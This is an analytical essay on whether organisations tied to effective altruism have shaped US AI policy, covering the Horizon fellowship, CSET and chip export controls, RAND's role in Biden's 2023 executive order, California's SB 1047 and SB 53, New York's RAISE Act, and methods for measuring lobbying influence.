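The organisations did become more powerful, and people who first noticed this in 2023 were right. Their grants grew, fellows they paid worked in Congress, and people with ties to the movement sat on OpenAI's board. But complaints have not risen and fallen with the movement's access to government. That access probably peaked in 2023, when President Biden's officials were writing the executive order on AI. The fiercest attacks came 20 months after Trump cancelled that order, when the movement had few allies in the White House. By then, though, its money for election campaigns had grown, which strengthens the case that its reach was rising.

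Progress in AI made more people care who shaped the rules for it. In 2015, hardly anyone would have minded if a small group had briefed every senator about superintelligence. By 2026, in Futrelle's view, spending on AI was supporting the stock market, so anyone able to slow AI down had power over people's savings. Progress also discredited the claim that the subject was science fiction, which made the argument about waste less useful to critics.

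Nolan and Forlini report that Trump and other opponents of new AI rules also attack effective altruism to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. Its membership makes the movement an easy target. In a 2024 survey they cite, 70% of members were left-leaning, about 69% were men and 75% were white. Some also favour open borders, which Trump's supporters strongly oppose.

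The timing supports this explanation for the September 2026 campaign. Reporters trace the campaign to warnings from company leaders and the fall in share prices, not to a new grant or law. The explanation is less convincing for November 2023, when the complaints followed a real use of power, although investors such as Khosla stood to lose a lot. AI progress was necessary in both cases, because without it outsiders would have cared little about OpenAI's board or a speech by Amodei.

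Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in the movement's defence, told Roytburg that the support of some wealthy people is no argument against taking AI risk seriously. By the same reasoning, the administration could be right that the movement has influence, even though it wants to avoid regulation.

### Can money be both wasted and dangerous?

A simple formula helps to separate the charges:

**Value per dollar = (change in the probability of a policy × value of that policy) ÷ cost**

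Suppose a group receives $5 million to campaign for a law requiring licences for the most advanced AI models. A supporter thinks the law would do $50 billion of good, and an opponent thinks it would do as much damage. If the grant raises the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, the supporter values it at $500 million, or $100 for every dollar spent, and the opponent counts an equal loss. If the grant raises the chance by only one in a million, the expected gain or loss is one cent per dollar.

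Critics who call the grant a waste mean that its result was close to zero, usually because the campaign changed nothing. Those who call it harmful influence mean that the law does more harm than good and that the grant raised its chance of passing enough to matter. Nobody can consistently make both claims about the same grant and the same law. Even a small increase in that chance can do great harm if the law is bad enough.

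The charges of waste and influence can both be true of a whole movement. If a funder spends $90 million on research that nobody uses and $10 million on a campaign that passes a bad law, most of the money is wasted and the rest does damage. Both charges can even apply to a single grant if it has more than one effect. A critic of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI could reasonably think that it did almost nothing for safety and also helped a risky company to grow.

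Faine Greenwood, who studies drones, makes both the waste and the influence charge in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026). Greenwood imagines a country that neglects the danger of drones hitting passenger jets and pays enthusiasts to study super-intelligent dogs with thumbs. The enthusiasts then help the drone companies set up what looks like a cartel. The two charges are consistent, because one is about useless research and the other is about a harmful cartel. The comparison is weak, however, because several companies are openly trying to build superintelligent AI and nobody is trying to breed such dogs.

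Sacks is also consistent, because he does not call the money wasted. But the $1 billion he cites is a cost, which is the denominator in the formula. It is not evidence that the money changed anybody's mind or any law, and if the money changed nothing, a larger sum means more waste. To show influence, Sacks needs evidence about what would have happened without the money.

Some critics use "waste" to mean any spending that does less good than bed nets. On that definition a harmful grant is also wasteful, so critics can call a grant both without contradiction. But the word is then much less informative, because it covers both a grant that did nothing and a grant that did serious damage.

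### Supporters who want it both ways

Supporters can also list influence as a success and describe the groups as small and outspent without contradicting themselves. *Freddie deBoer is wrong about effective altruism*, a defence on the movement's forum, credits effective altruists with improving some countries' COVID policies and playing a large part in the campaign to build more housing. It also repeats Alexander's description of them as "an incredibly small group". A small group that changes a policy gets a lot for its money, which is what effective altruists hope to do.

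A group can have influence even when its opponents outspend it. Suppose a bill has a 50% chance of passing. An industry spends $50 million against it and lowers the chance to 30%, and then a safety group spends $5 million and raises it to 35%. The industry spent ten times as much but had only four times the effect, so the safety group had more effect per dollar.

Supporters are inconsistent when they use the group's small size to dismiss questions about its power. If the group claims five points of credit in a letter to donors, it cannot tell a reporter that it was too small to matter. Anyone who accepts the political items on Alexander's list as successes has to accept that critics may ask who gave the movement that role. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action complains that the other side has all the money, but this does not answer the critics' questions about results.

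Supporters must also count the results that went badly. In the forum discussion of *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, a commenter called elifland agreed that the movement had done some very good things but did not think Alexander had shown that its overall effect was positive. elifland pointed out that surveys suggest most of its leaders and most committed members give the greatest weight to dangers to humanity's long-term future, with AI prominent among them. By the movement's own standards, then, the lives saved by bed nets are not enough to show that its overall effect is good. If influence over AI companies and AI laws is as important as supporters believe, a mistake there could outweigh a great deal of good done elsewhere.

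## What evidence should change a critic's or a supporter's mind?

Evidence should change someone's mind about a group's influence only if it would have been much less likely had the group made no difference. Most of the evidence people cite in this dispute fails that test. Bills pass and fail for many reasons, rich lobbies often lose, and a group's supporters and critics both have motives to exaggerate its power. Dated drafts and recorded changes of position are more informative, but they are harder to get.

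### Why influence is hard to measure

*The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), by the political scientist Steven Teles and the former foundation official Mark Schmitt, compares two American campaigns. Advocates of health care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars over many years on research, coalitions and local organising, and Congress passed a law in 2010. Advocates of a cap on carbon emissions made a similar effort, with support from rich environmental groups, large companies and a former vice president's Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. If so, the results alone are poor evidence of how well either campaign spent its money.

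Teles and Schmitt give several reasons why advocacy is harder to evaluate than a food bank. An issue can stall for decades and then move suddenly. Opponents adapt, so a tactic such as flooding Congress with phone calls stops working once everyone uses it. One organisation's work can also benefit others. A group that trains young advocates and keeps losing them to more prominent employers may be doing its job well, which matters for judging fellowship programmes in AI policy. And after any victory several groups will claim to have been decisive, although Teles and Schmitt believe that no successful campaign is the work of one organisation.

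They advise funders to judge whole portfolios over long periods and to rely on trained judgement, much as an intelligence analyst weighs sources she knows to be biased. This is sensible advice for choosing grants, but it helps little in a public dispute, because a critic has no reason to trust the private judgement of a funder's staff. A later article, Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy*, scores a campaign on nine conditions, including effective champions and favourable timing, which are easier to check. But the scores describe a campaign's prospects, and a campaign with excellent prospects might have succeeded without the extra money.

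Teles and Schmitt also want evaluators to ask whether a victory lasts. Airline deregulation survived strong early opposition, while the 1986 tax reform gradually unravelled. By this standard, an executive order that the next president cancels is worth less than a modest rule that stays in force.

### How well does money predict success?

The largest study of American lobbying found that money poorly predicts who wins. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues over four years. They chose the issues by asking randomly selected lobbyists what they had worked on most recently. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. On the 64 issues where the team could compare the two sides' lobbying budgets, the bigger spender won 52% of the time.

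*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes one case in which a rich campaign lost even though nobody had organised against it. Telephone companies wanted to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills that dated from 1898 and had helped pay for the Spanish-American War. They had well-connected lobbyists, nearly 100 allied groups and public opinion on their side. In May 2000 the House passed their bill with two votes against, but the Senate put it off. A last attempt to repeal the tax was part of a larger bill that the president vetoed for other reasons. By the next Congress, the budget surplus had gone.

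Money predicts so little partly because a well-funded campaign tends to provoke a well-funded response, and partly because rich and poor groups are often on the same side, so they win or lose together. Leech and colleagues add that groups often donate to politicians who already agree with them, which makes it hard to tell whether a donation changed anything. The president's position mattered more than money. The administration actively defended the existing policy on 18 of the issues, and within two years policy had changed significantly on only one of them.

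Wealth could still matter in politics despite this finding. Existing policy may already favour the wealthy because they won earlier fights, so they can lose most new ones and still be ahead. Other studies give money a larger role. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the 98 issues with work by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page on more than 2,000 policy questions, in which the positions of leading interest groups and industries predicted policy much better than public opinion did. Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) disputes Gilens and Page's claim to have measured cause and effect. Even if they are right, the two findings are compatible, because Gilens and Page compared organised interests with ordinary citizens, whereas Baumgartner's team compared opposing sides that usually both included organised interests.

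More recent work suggests that money helps in some settings and through some tactics. A study of six European climate issues, *Affluence, congruence and lobbying success in EU climate policy*, found that groups were more likely to get what they wanted if they were rich and if the public agreed with them. McKay, writing for LSE (2013), found from a survey of nearly 800 lobbyists that money alone did not make an organisation more successful, though it was associated with certain tactics that did. *How Lobbying Matters* (2025), a review of newer research, describes lobbyists exchanging money for access, persuading officials with information, and mobilising citizens or coalitions. Most EA-linked AI groups would have to rely mainly on persuasion, since their funders pay for research and briefings.

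Some effective altruists have reviewed this literature themselves. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, on the EA Forum, reports 85% confidence that lobbying with information can change policy, 80% that well-resourced groups are generally no more likely to win, and 70% that a dollar spent against a proposal does more than a dollar spent for it. If so, an AI safety group is at a disadvantage when it asks for a new AI law and at an advantage when it opposes a federal law that would override state ones. *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying*, also on the forum, found only one study that isolates the effect of lobbying, and that study covers a single issue, so any general figure for what a dollar of lobbying achieves is mostly guesswork.

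A group's budget should therefore change nobody's mind very much, whether it is the $1 billion that David Sacks complains of or the industry's larger lobbying budget. The 98 issues are also a limited guide to AI in 2026, because the fieldwork began in 1999, about a decade before the first super PACs, and covered lobbying in Washington, which accounts for very little of the EA-linked money. In *“Lobbying and Policy Change” 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues are revisiting the same issues to see whether the same sides are still winning.

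### Decisions, agendas and wants

Political scientists once looked for power mainly in contested decisions. When Robert Dahl studied New Haven around 1960, he found that different groups prevailed on different issues and concluded that no single elite ran the city. His critics replied that the powerful may also decide which issues come up. Later theorists added that the most effective power shapes what people want, so no conflict arises.

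All three kinds of power matter in the argument about AI. A group wins a decision when a legislature passes the audit requirement it asked for. It sets the agenda when a committee spends its only hearing on human extinction and doesn't discuss discriminatory hiring software, which is roughly what AlgorithmWatch fears. It shapes what people want when a training programme produces congressional staff who already favour audits and so don't need to be lobbied.

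Evidence about one kind of power can mislead people about another. Andreas Dür, a political scientist who studies lobbying in the European Union, imagines a researcher who watches a proposal become law with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups had no effect. Those groups may have settled its contents before officials published the first draft. Supporters who point out that Congress has passed no strict AI law still have to answer the complaint that these organisations influence which issues get attention. Critics need more evidence than newspaper discussion of extinction to show that any law changed.

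Influence over what people want is the hardest kind to prove, because people may have good reasons of their own for what they believe. Officials who worry about AI may have read a report that Open Philanthropy paid for, or they may have noticed how quickly AI systems were improving. To blame or credit the money, critics or supporters would need to show that similar people who never encountered the funded message worry less.

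### Three methods and their errors

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) compares the main methods, the simplest of which is to ask the people involved. Participants can take account of every channel at once, from private meetings to public campaigns, but their answers measure perceived influence. A group may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down so that opponents don't mobilise. Rivals may exaggerate it to create a backlash. In European trade policy, campaigning charities and business lobbyists each complain about the other's influence.

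In the argument over AI, both supporters and critics have motives to exaggerate the movement's power. Supporters who credit it with drawing attention to AI risk are often speaking to donors or defending its record, and Sacks wants voters to resent it. Their agreement that the movement is powerful should therefore not count as independent confirmation.

Researchers can also compare the outcome with what each group wanted. This method can reveal influence that nobody observed, and it works for large numbers of decisions. Dür thinks it tends to overestimate influence, because a group may get its way by luck, or because voters or a stronger ally wanted the same thing. It can also underestimate influence, since a group that wins only a fifth of its fights may have won all the ones it cared about, and a group that loses may have prevented something worse.

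Judging groups' influence by how close the outcome is to what they wanted is especially unfair to groups with ambitious demands. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how strict an AI law is, and the law would score 20 without any lobbying. One group demands 100 and pushes the law up to 40. Another would have liked 45 and does nothing. The outcome is 60 points from what the active group wanted and only 5 from what the idle group wanted, so this method ranks the idle group as more influential, though it had no influence. Campaigners who ask for a halt to AI development and get a reporting requirement could look like failures for the same reason.

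The remaining method, process tracing, follows a decision step by step through documents and interviews. For an AI fellowship, the steps might be the grant, the fellow's job in a senator's office, a memo, a change in a bill's wording, and the vote. Reporters who found fellows in congressional offices established the early steps, which show reach. To show influence, they would also need to find the memo and the change in wording.

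Process tracing tends to underestimate influence, because private lobbying leaves gaps in the evidence that a strict researcher may read as proof that nothing happened. Researchers also have no agreed standard for judging influence. Dür cites a study that rated an oil companies' forum as not particularly influential because its successes concerned technical questions, even though the forum had fought off a European compensation fund for oil pollution. Because each case takes so much work, researchers cover few of them and often choose the most heated conflicts, which may not be typical.

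Dür recommends combining methods so that their opposite errors partly cancel out. The case that a group had influence is strong if it got what it wanted, its rivals credit it with the result, and the documents show how it happened. When the methods give different results, no formula reconciles them, but it would be a mistake to pick the more exciting result.

### How far should one piece of evidence move a belief?

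Bayes' rule shows how much a given piece of evidence should change a belief:

**New belief = (p × T) ÷ (p × T + (1 − p) × F)**

Here p is the starting belief that a claim is true, T is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and F is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose someone is 30% confident that a group was decisive for an AI bill, where "decisive" generously means that the group's work raised the bill's chance of passing from 50% to 60%. If the bill passes, that confidence should rise only slightly, to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.35), or 34%.

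Now suppose that, before the vote, the same person sees a drafting record in which the sponsor's office replaces its own text with the group's. A lot of drafting leaves no trace, so such a record might turn up only 40% of the time if the group was decisive, and 5% of the time if it was not. The person's belief that the group was decisive rises from 30% to 77%.

| Evidence | Chance if the group was decisive | Chance if it was not | Belief, starting from 30% |
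|---|---|---|---|
| The bill passes | 60% | 50% | 34% |
| The bill fails | 40% | 50% | 26% |
| A drafting record shows the group's text adopted | 40% | 5% | 77% |
| A search finds no such record | 60% | 95% | 21% |
| The bill passes and the record exists | 24% | 2.5% | 80% |

The last row assumes that the vote and the record are independent evidence. Even if the group's support had guaranteed that the bill would pass, the vote alone would raise the belief only to 46%, because the bill had an even chance without it. The passage of an unlikely bill is stronger evidence. If the group raised a bill's chance from 2% to 12%, the same ten points, passage would raise the belief to 72%.

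The record is weaker evidence if the 5% figure is too low. If 20 organisations had sent the office the same paragraph, the chance of finding it in the bill without this group's help might be 30%, and the belief would rise only to 36%. Adopted text is also better evidence that a group influenced a bill's wording than that it helped the bill pass. The Center for AI Policy, for example, got its edits into bills that never passed.

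Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, classifies evidence by how strongly it supports or weakens a claim. The drafting record is close to what he calls a smoking gun, evidence that strongly supports a claim when found but weakens it only somewhat when missing. The date of the group's first contact with the sponsor is a hoop test, which a claim must pass to survive but which does not confirm it. If that contact came after the office had finished the text, the group did not write it. Earlier contact would not show that the group did, because many others also made contact by then. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, apply this kind of reasoning to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana.

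Nobody knows the true percentages for an AI bill, and the ones above are invented. Writing percentages down is still useful because it shows a critic and a supporter where they disagree. They may have started from different beliefs, or they may disagree about how often a congressional office would adopt a group's text without being persuaded by it. Interviews with congressional staff could help settle the second question.

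### Tests for four claims

Hardly anyone in this dispute seems to have said in advance what would change their mind. Holden Karnofsky and Dylan Matthews explained afterwards why they had changed theirs, but their reasons concerned the danger from AI. Those reasons do not show whether a particular grant reduced that danger or gained anyone political power, so they are not much help in judging the claims in the table.

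| Claim | What would raise belief | What would lower belief | Where to find the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money was wasted | Nobody outside the movement uses the funded work, or others produced the same work without grants | Companies or governments rely on work that nobody else would have paid for | Citations, AI companies' safety reports, funders' files on rejected applicants |
| The money bought decisive influence | Officials changed their position or wording after contact with a group, and nobody else had asked for the same change | Officials held the same view before any contact, or similar states without such groups adopted the same rule | Dated drafts, officials' diaries, consultation responses, freedom-of-information requests, lobbying and election filings |
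| The money serves AI companies | Groups back rules that mainly burden competitors of companies their donors own, or go quiet when those companies object | Groups keep campaigning for rules that those companies oppose and that would cost them money | Letters on bills, shareholder records, company filings, grant agreements |
| The money made AI safer | A funded test or method led a company to delay or repair a model, and the repair held up in new tests | Companies were already building the same safeguard, or the funded work mainly made models more capable | Companies' reports on new models, outside evaluators' reports, incident records, old and new versions of safety policies |

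A fair test must be able to come out either way. If a critic treats a group's support for a company's favoured bill as proof of corruption and its opposition as a disguise, neither position could count against the charge. A supporter makes the same mistake by crediting safety research whenever a model behaves well and blaming a lack of funding whenever one misbehaves.

The claims can also be partly true. A rule can both protect the public and burden a company's rivals, so evidence that the company gains does not show that the public loses. A grant might have only a small effect on a law and still be worth its cost.

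Funders already have some of the best evidence about waste in their files. They could compare the projects they barely approved with those they barely rejected. The grants added little if most rejected applicants found other money and did similar work, but at least made the work possible if most gave up. The Center for AI Policy mostly gave up after it was rejected, but one case can't show how often that happens.

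## Have these organisations changed government policy?

Organisations with ties to effective altruism (EA) helped write President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and two Californian AI bills, so they have clearly influenced the wording of government policy. It is much harder to show that they decided whether any policy took effect. Many of their gains shrank or disappeared. President Trump cancelled the order, California's governor vetoed the stricter bill, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the leading bills on advanced AI.

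### Fellows whom outsiders pay

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical backgrounds, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and pays them to work for officials. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot explains the programme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows spend about ten weeks learning part-time how Washington works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. When a fellow and an office choose each other, Horizon pays for a year or two of full-time work, at no cost to the office.

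Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 in 2023. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship* (2026) lists salaries of $130,000 for fellows, $78,000 for junior fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows.

Open Philanthropy incubated the Horizon fellowship and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon also has donors with no known link to the movement, such as the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. This money is harder to trace because both organisations manage giving accounts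 for donors whose names they need not publish.

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a federal agency can borrow an employee from a university or nonprofit for up to two years, and extend the loan for two more. OPM, the government's personnel office, leaves each agency to decide which organisations qualify. Borrowed employees must follow federal ethics rules, whoever pays them. The Act is about federal agencies. Different rules apply to Congress, and press reports often confuse the two. For example, the Washington Examiner and Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, both write that the Act lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill.

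House and Senate ethics rules ban private subsidies for official work but make an exception for congressional fellowships that mainly educate the fellow. Under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), a member should not give a fellow duties that directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars fellows from working on a funder's interests when most of their funding comes from one person, company or industry.

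On a strict reading, the Senate rule seems to conflict with a fellow working on AI while most of Horizon's money came from Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. But it is unclear whether a donor's wish for safer AI counts as an "interest", and the rule may not apply to a fellow whose programme has many donors.

Congress hardly enforces these rules for anybody. Senate supervisors must publicly report who pays a fellow and how much. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* examined 442 such reports from 2016 to 2018 and found that about 14% omitted the source of the money. A programme that raises money from others can name itself as the source, and one whose sponsors included Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute did so. Of 230 Senate placements in a directory of science fellows, only 30% had both required forms on file. The House had no reporting requirement.

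POGO also found a nuclear engineer who worked on a Senate energy bill while receiving $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society, which had lobbied for some of the bill's provisions. The practice is older than Horizon and common outside the EA movement, including in the executive branch. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, indirectly paid an official in Biden's White House science office who became the office's chief of staff.

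### Politico's report on the fellows

Horizon became widely known in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into AI regulation, and each of his three main partners, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, had one of these fellows. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House and Senate committees that would handle AI bills.

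Politico documented where the fellows worked and who paid them. Its larger claim, that they had close ties to a network "pushing Washington to focus on the technology's long-term risks", was an inference from the funder's known views and the fellows' positions. Critics feared that this focus would distract Congress from rules that would restrain companies now. As Lazzaro relays it, the investigation did not identify any clause that a fellow had written or any senator whose mind a fellow had changed.

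Lazzaro's own summary goes further and describes the network as "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" is too strong, because Horizon publishes a list of its fellows, although few voters would have known to look for it. Tim Stretton of POGO called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to place its people in Congress. That criticism fits the fellow from OpenAI better than Horizon, since Open Philanthropy is a foundation and often funds critics of the industry.

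Zwetsloot replied that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off". He said Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want a particular policy outcome. But a funder doesn't need to give instructions if the people who apply already share its concerns. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows span the political spectrum, and a source close to the institute said that some were sceptical of EA. Some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. The Examiner counted nine fellows who had worked in Republican congressional offices and six who had worked in Democratic ones.

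The case of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, illustrates the limits of the evidence. He had a Horizon fellow in his office when he introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips, and many people worried about AI risk favour limits on selling such chips to China. The fellow was in a position to influence the bill, but Banks already took a hard line on China, and his office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with it. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law.

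Supporters have not measured the fellows' influence either. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service, but people who apply to such a scheme already want a career in government. Founders Pledge itself considered it too early to judge the programme's effect on careers, let alone on laws.

### CSET and the chip controls

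The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has influenced policy through its research and by supplying government with staff. Jason Matheny, who has long had ties to effective altruism, founded it in 2019. Open Philanthropy gave it $97 million over its first three years, which was almost all its funding.

Matheny joined Biden's White House in March 2021. He then brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under the Personnel Act, according to records that the Washington Examiner obtained through a freedom-of-information request and reported in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his White House work, which weakens the suggestion that a donor did.

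Buchanan, who had worked at CSET, helped to design the limits that the administration began placing on sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. CSET researchers had already published proposals for controlling the machines that make such chips, and the centre's ideas reached the officials who wrote the policy.

Critics disagree about whom the policy served. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accuses the movement's think tanks of using their access to present AI as a new arms race. The Examiner points out that Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, later urged Trump to keep the controls. But Anthropic was a new company with no product when Buchanan entered the White House, so its support four years later is weak evidence that he designed the policy for its benefit. Buchanan says he obeyed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden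 and the senior White House staff".

The stronger rival explanation is that the US government was already moving towards such controls. Trump's first administration had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from many chips and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines. CSET may well have made the controls more precise or brought them forward, but some version of them would probably have been introduced without it.

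### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND has done research for the US government since the 1940s and is too large and too old to be an EA organisation. It is tied to the movement through Matheny, who became its chief executive in 2022, and through gifts from Open Philanthropy that he could spend as he liked. He used the first, of $5.5 million, for a technology policy training scheme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million in October 2023, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), and later added $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

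Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop safety standards and required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about the training and their safety test results. People worried about catastrophic risk had wanted the government to have this kind of information.

In December, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND had played a key role in the order. A letter from Senator Ted Cruz to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), repeats part of Bordelon's account. RAND staff reportedly gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in Section 4. A few days before the signing, Matheny told colleagues that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". RAND replied that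 it had supplied initial recommendations for some provisions, and a spokesperson later said that Matheny himself had no role in writing the order.

Cruz adds that the order includes all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher, made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. This alone would prove little, because Alstott testified only six weeks before the signing and may have known what officials were planning. But RAND also agrees that it made recommendations, and its chief executive privately took credit. Together, this evidence makes RAND's influence on Section 4 unusually well documented.

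Cruz's letter is less reliable about motives. It calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies, which it has never been. It also describes Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic, although he had stepped down in December 2023. But he was a trustee while RAND worked on the order, so it was fair for Cruz to ask about the connection. Open Philanthropy made the $10.5 million gift in the month of the signing, which looks suspicious but also means the money came too late to pay for most of the drafting.

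The White House would probably have issued an order without RAND. ChatGPT had made AI a political priority, and in July 2023 seven companies had promised the administration they would test their models for dangers before release. The order also covered civil rights, workers, consumer fraud and immigration, subjects far from RAND's reported contribution. RAND's help probably made Section 4 stricter or more detailed.

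Trump cancelled Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His officials kept the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up in the weeks after the signing, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One of the bills now before Congress would give CAISI far more power than the order did.

Cruz kept looking for outside influence on how agencies carried out the order. He noted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* that the agencies had finished more than 100 tasks after hiring only 150 people for AI jobs, and he suspected that borrowed staff had done much of the work. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024) reported that he had asked the agencies for information. His suspicion was reasonable, because agencies don't have to report borrowed staff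 to OPM. But his requests aren't evidence that those staff changed the agencies' decisions.

### Two bills in California

Outside groups may also draft legislation. Senate rules, for example, let senators accept legislative language from anyone, so long as they do not direct an outside group to do Senate work. The Center for AI Policy got its edits into three federal bills this way. It also noticed phrases from its candidate questionnaire in a letter that Representative Tom Kean Jr. sent to AI companies. The shared phrases are some evidence that the Center influenced the letter, though it had an interest in finding them.

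In California the practice is more open, because an outside group can formally sponsor a bill. Sponsors usually help to draft the text and organise support for it. Three groups sponsored SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Only the Center for AI Safety's political arm, its Action Fund, has a clear tie to EA money. The others were Encode, a youth group that began by campaigning against the use of algorithms in bail decisions, and Economic Security Project Action, which works mainly on economic policy.

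The groups wanted any developer that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The bill would have let the state sue over disasters such as mass deaths or damage of at least $500 million. Wiener weakened it in August, partly at Anthropic's request. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta still objected, and Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress opposed the bill.

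The sponsors of California's SB 1047 had written much of the bill and got it through both houses by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that it applied only to the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Critics of the veto blamed industry lobbying. Newsom had reasons to listen to technology companies and to senior members of his own party, so his stated reasons may not have been his only ones.

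Newsom then asked a group of academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise the state. They recommended more transparency, reporting of dangerous incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that advice closely. Its sponsors were Encode, Economic Security Project Action and the Secure AI Project. The Secure AI Project has a much stronger tie to effective altruism than the other two, because its co-founder Nick Beckstead had run the FTX Future Fund. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

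The sponsors certainly influenced what SB 53 requires. It is less clear that they got it passed, because Newsom's experts had given him political cover and most leading companies already published the safety plans it requires. Making those plans compulsory still matters, because several companies had been weakening their voluntary promises.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. Encode and other safety groups campaigned for it, while technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to reject or rewrite it. Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it to be more like California's law. The legislature did so in 2026.

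| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Veto, 2024 | Law, 2025 | Passed by both houses | Law |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

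The groups lost the ban, and the fines were cut by 90%. But the groups kept the 72-hour deadline, and New York will have an office to oversee the largest developers. A $1 million fine is small for a company that earns billions of dollars a year, so the law depends mostly on publicity and on companies' fear of breaking it.

It is hard to tell how much of this the groups caused. Bores used to work in software and had his own views about AI. New York's legislators already had SB 1047 as an example of such a bill, and Hochul had SB 53 as a milder model. Safety groups had helped write both Californian bills, so they may have influenced New York even where they never met its legislators. The industry's influence is easier to see, because the text moved towards what companies wanted after they lobbied the governor.

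### The fight over state laws

Congress had passed no law of its own, so state laws became the main rules for advanced AI in America. Many AI companies and investors therefore wanted preemption, a federal law that would override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to one.

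Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Open Philanthropy has funded, campaigned against the ban, as did Encode. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-protection groups and the music industry also objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it, saying that it would let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. Her stated reasons did not include catastrophic risk. Safety groups may have helped to hold this coalition together, but no single group can plausibly claim credit for the 99-to-one vote. Campaigns that defend existing policy also usually win, as Baumgartner's team found.

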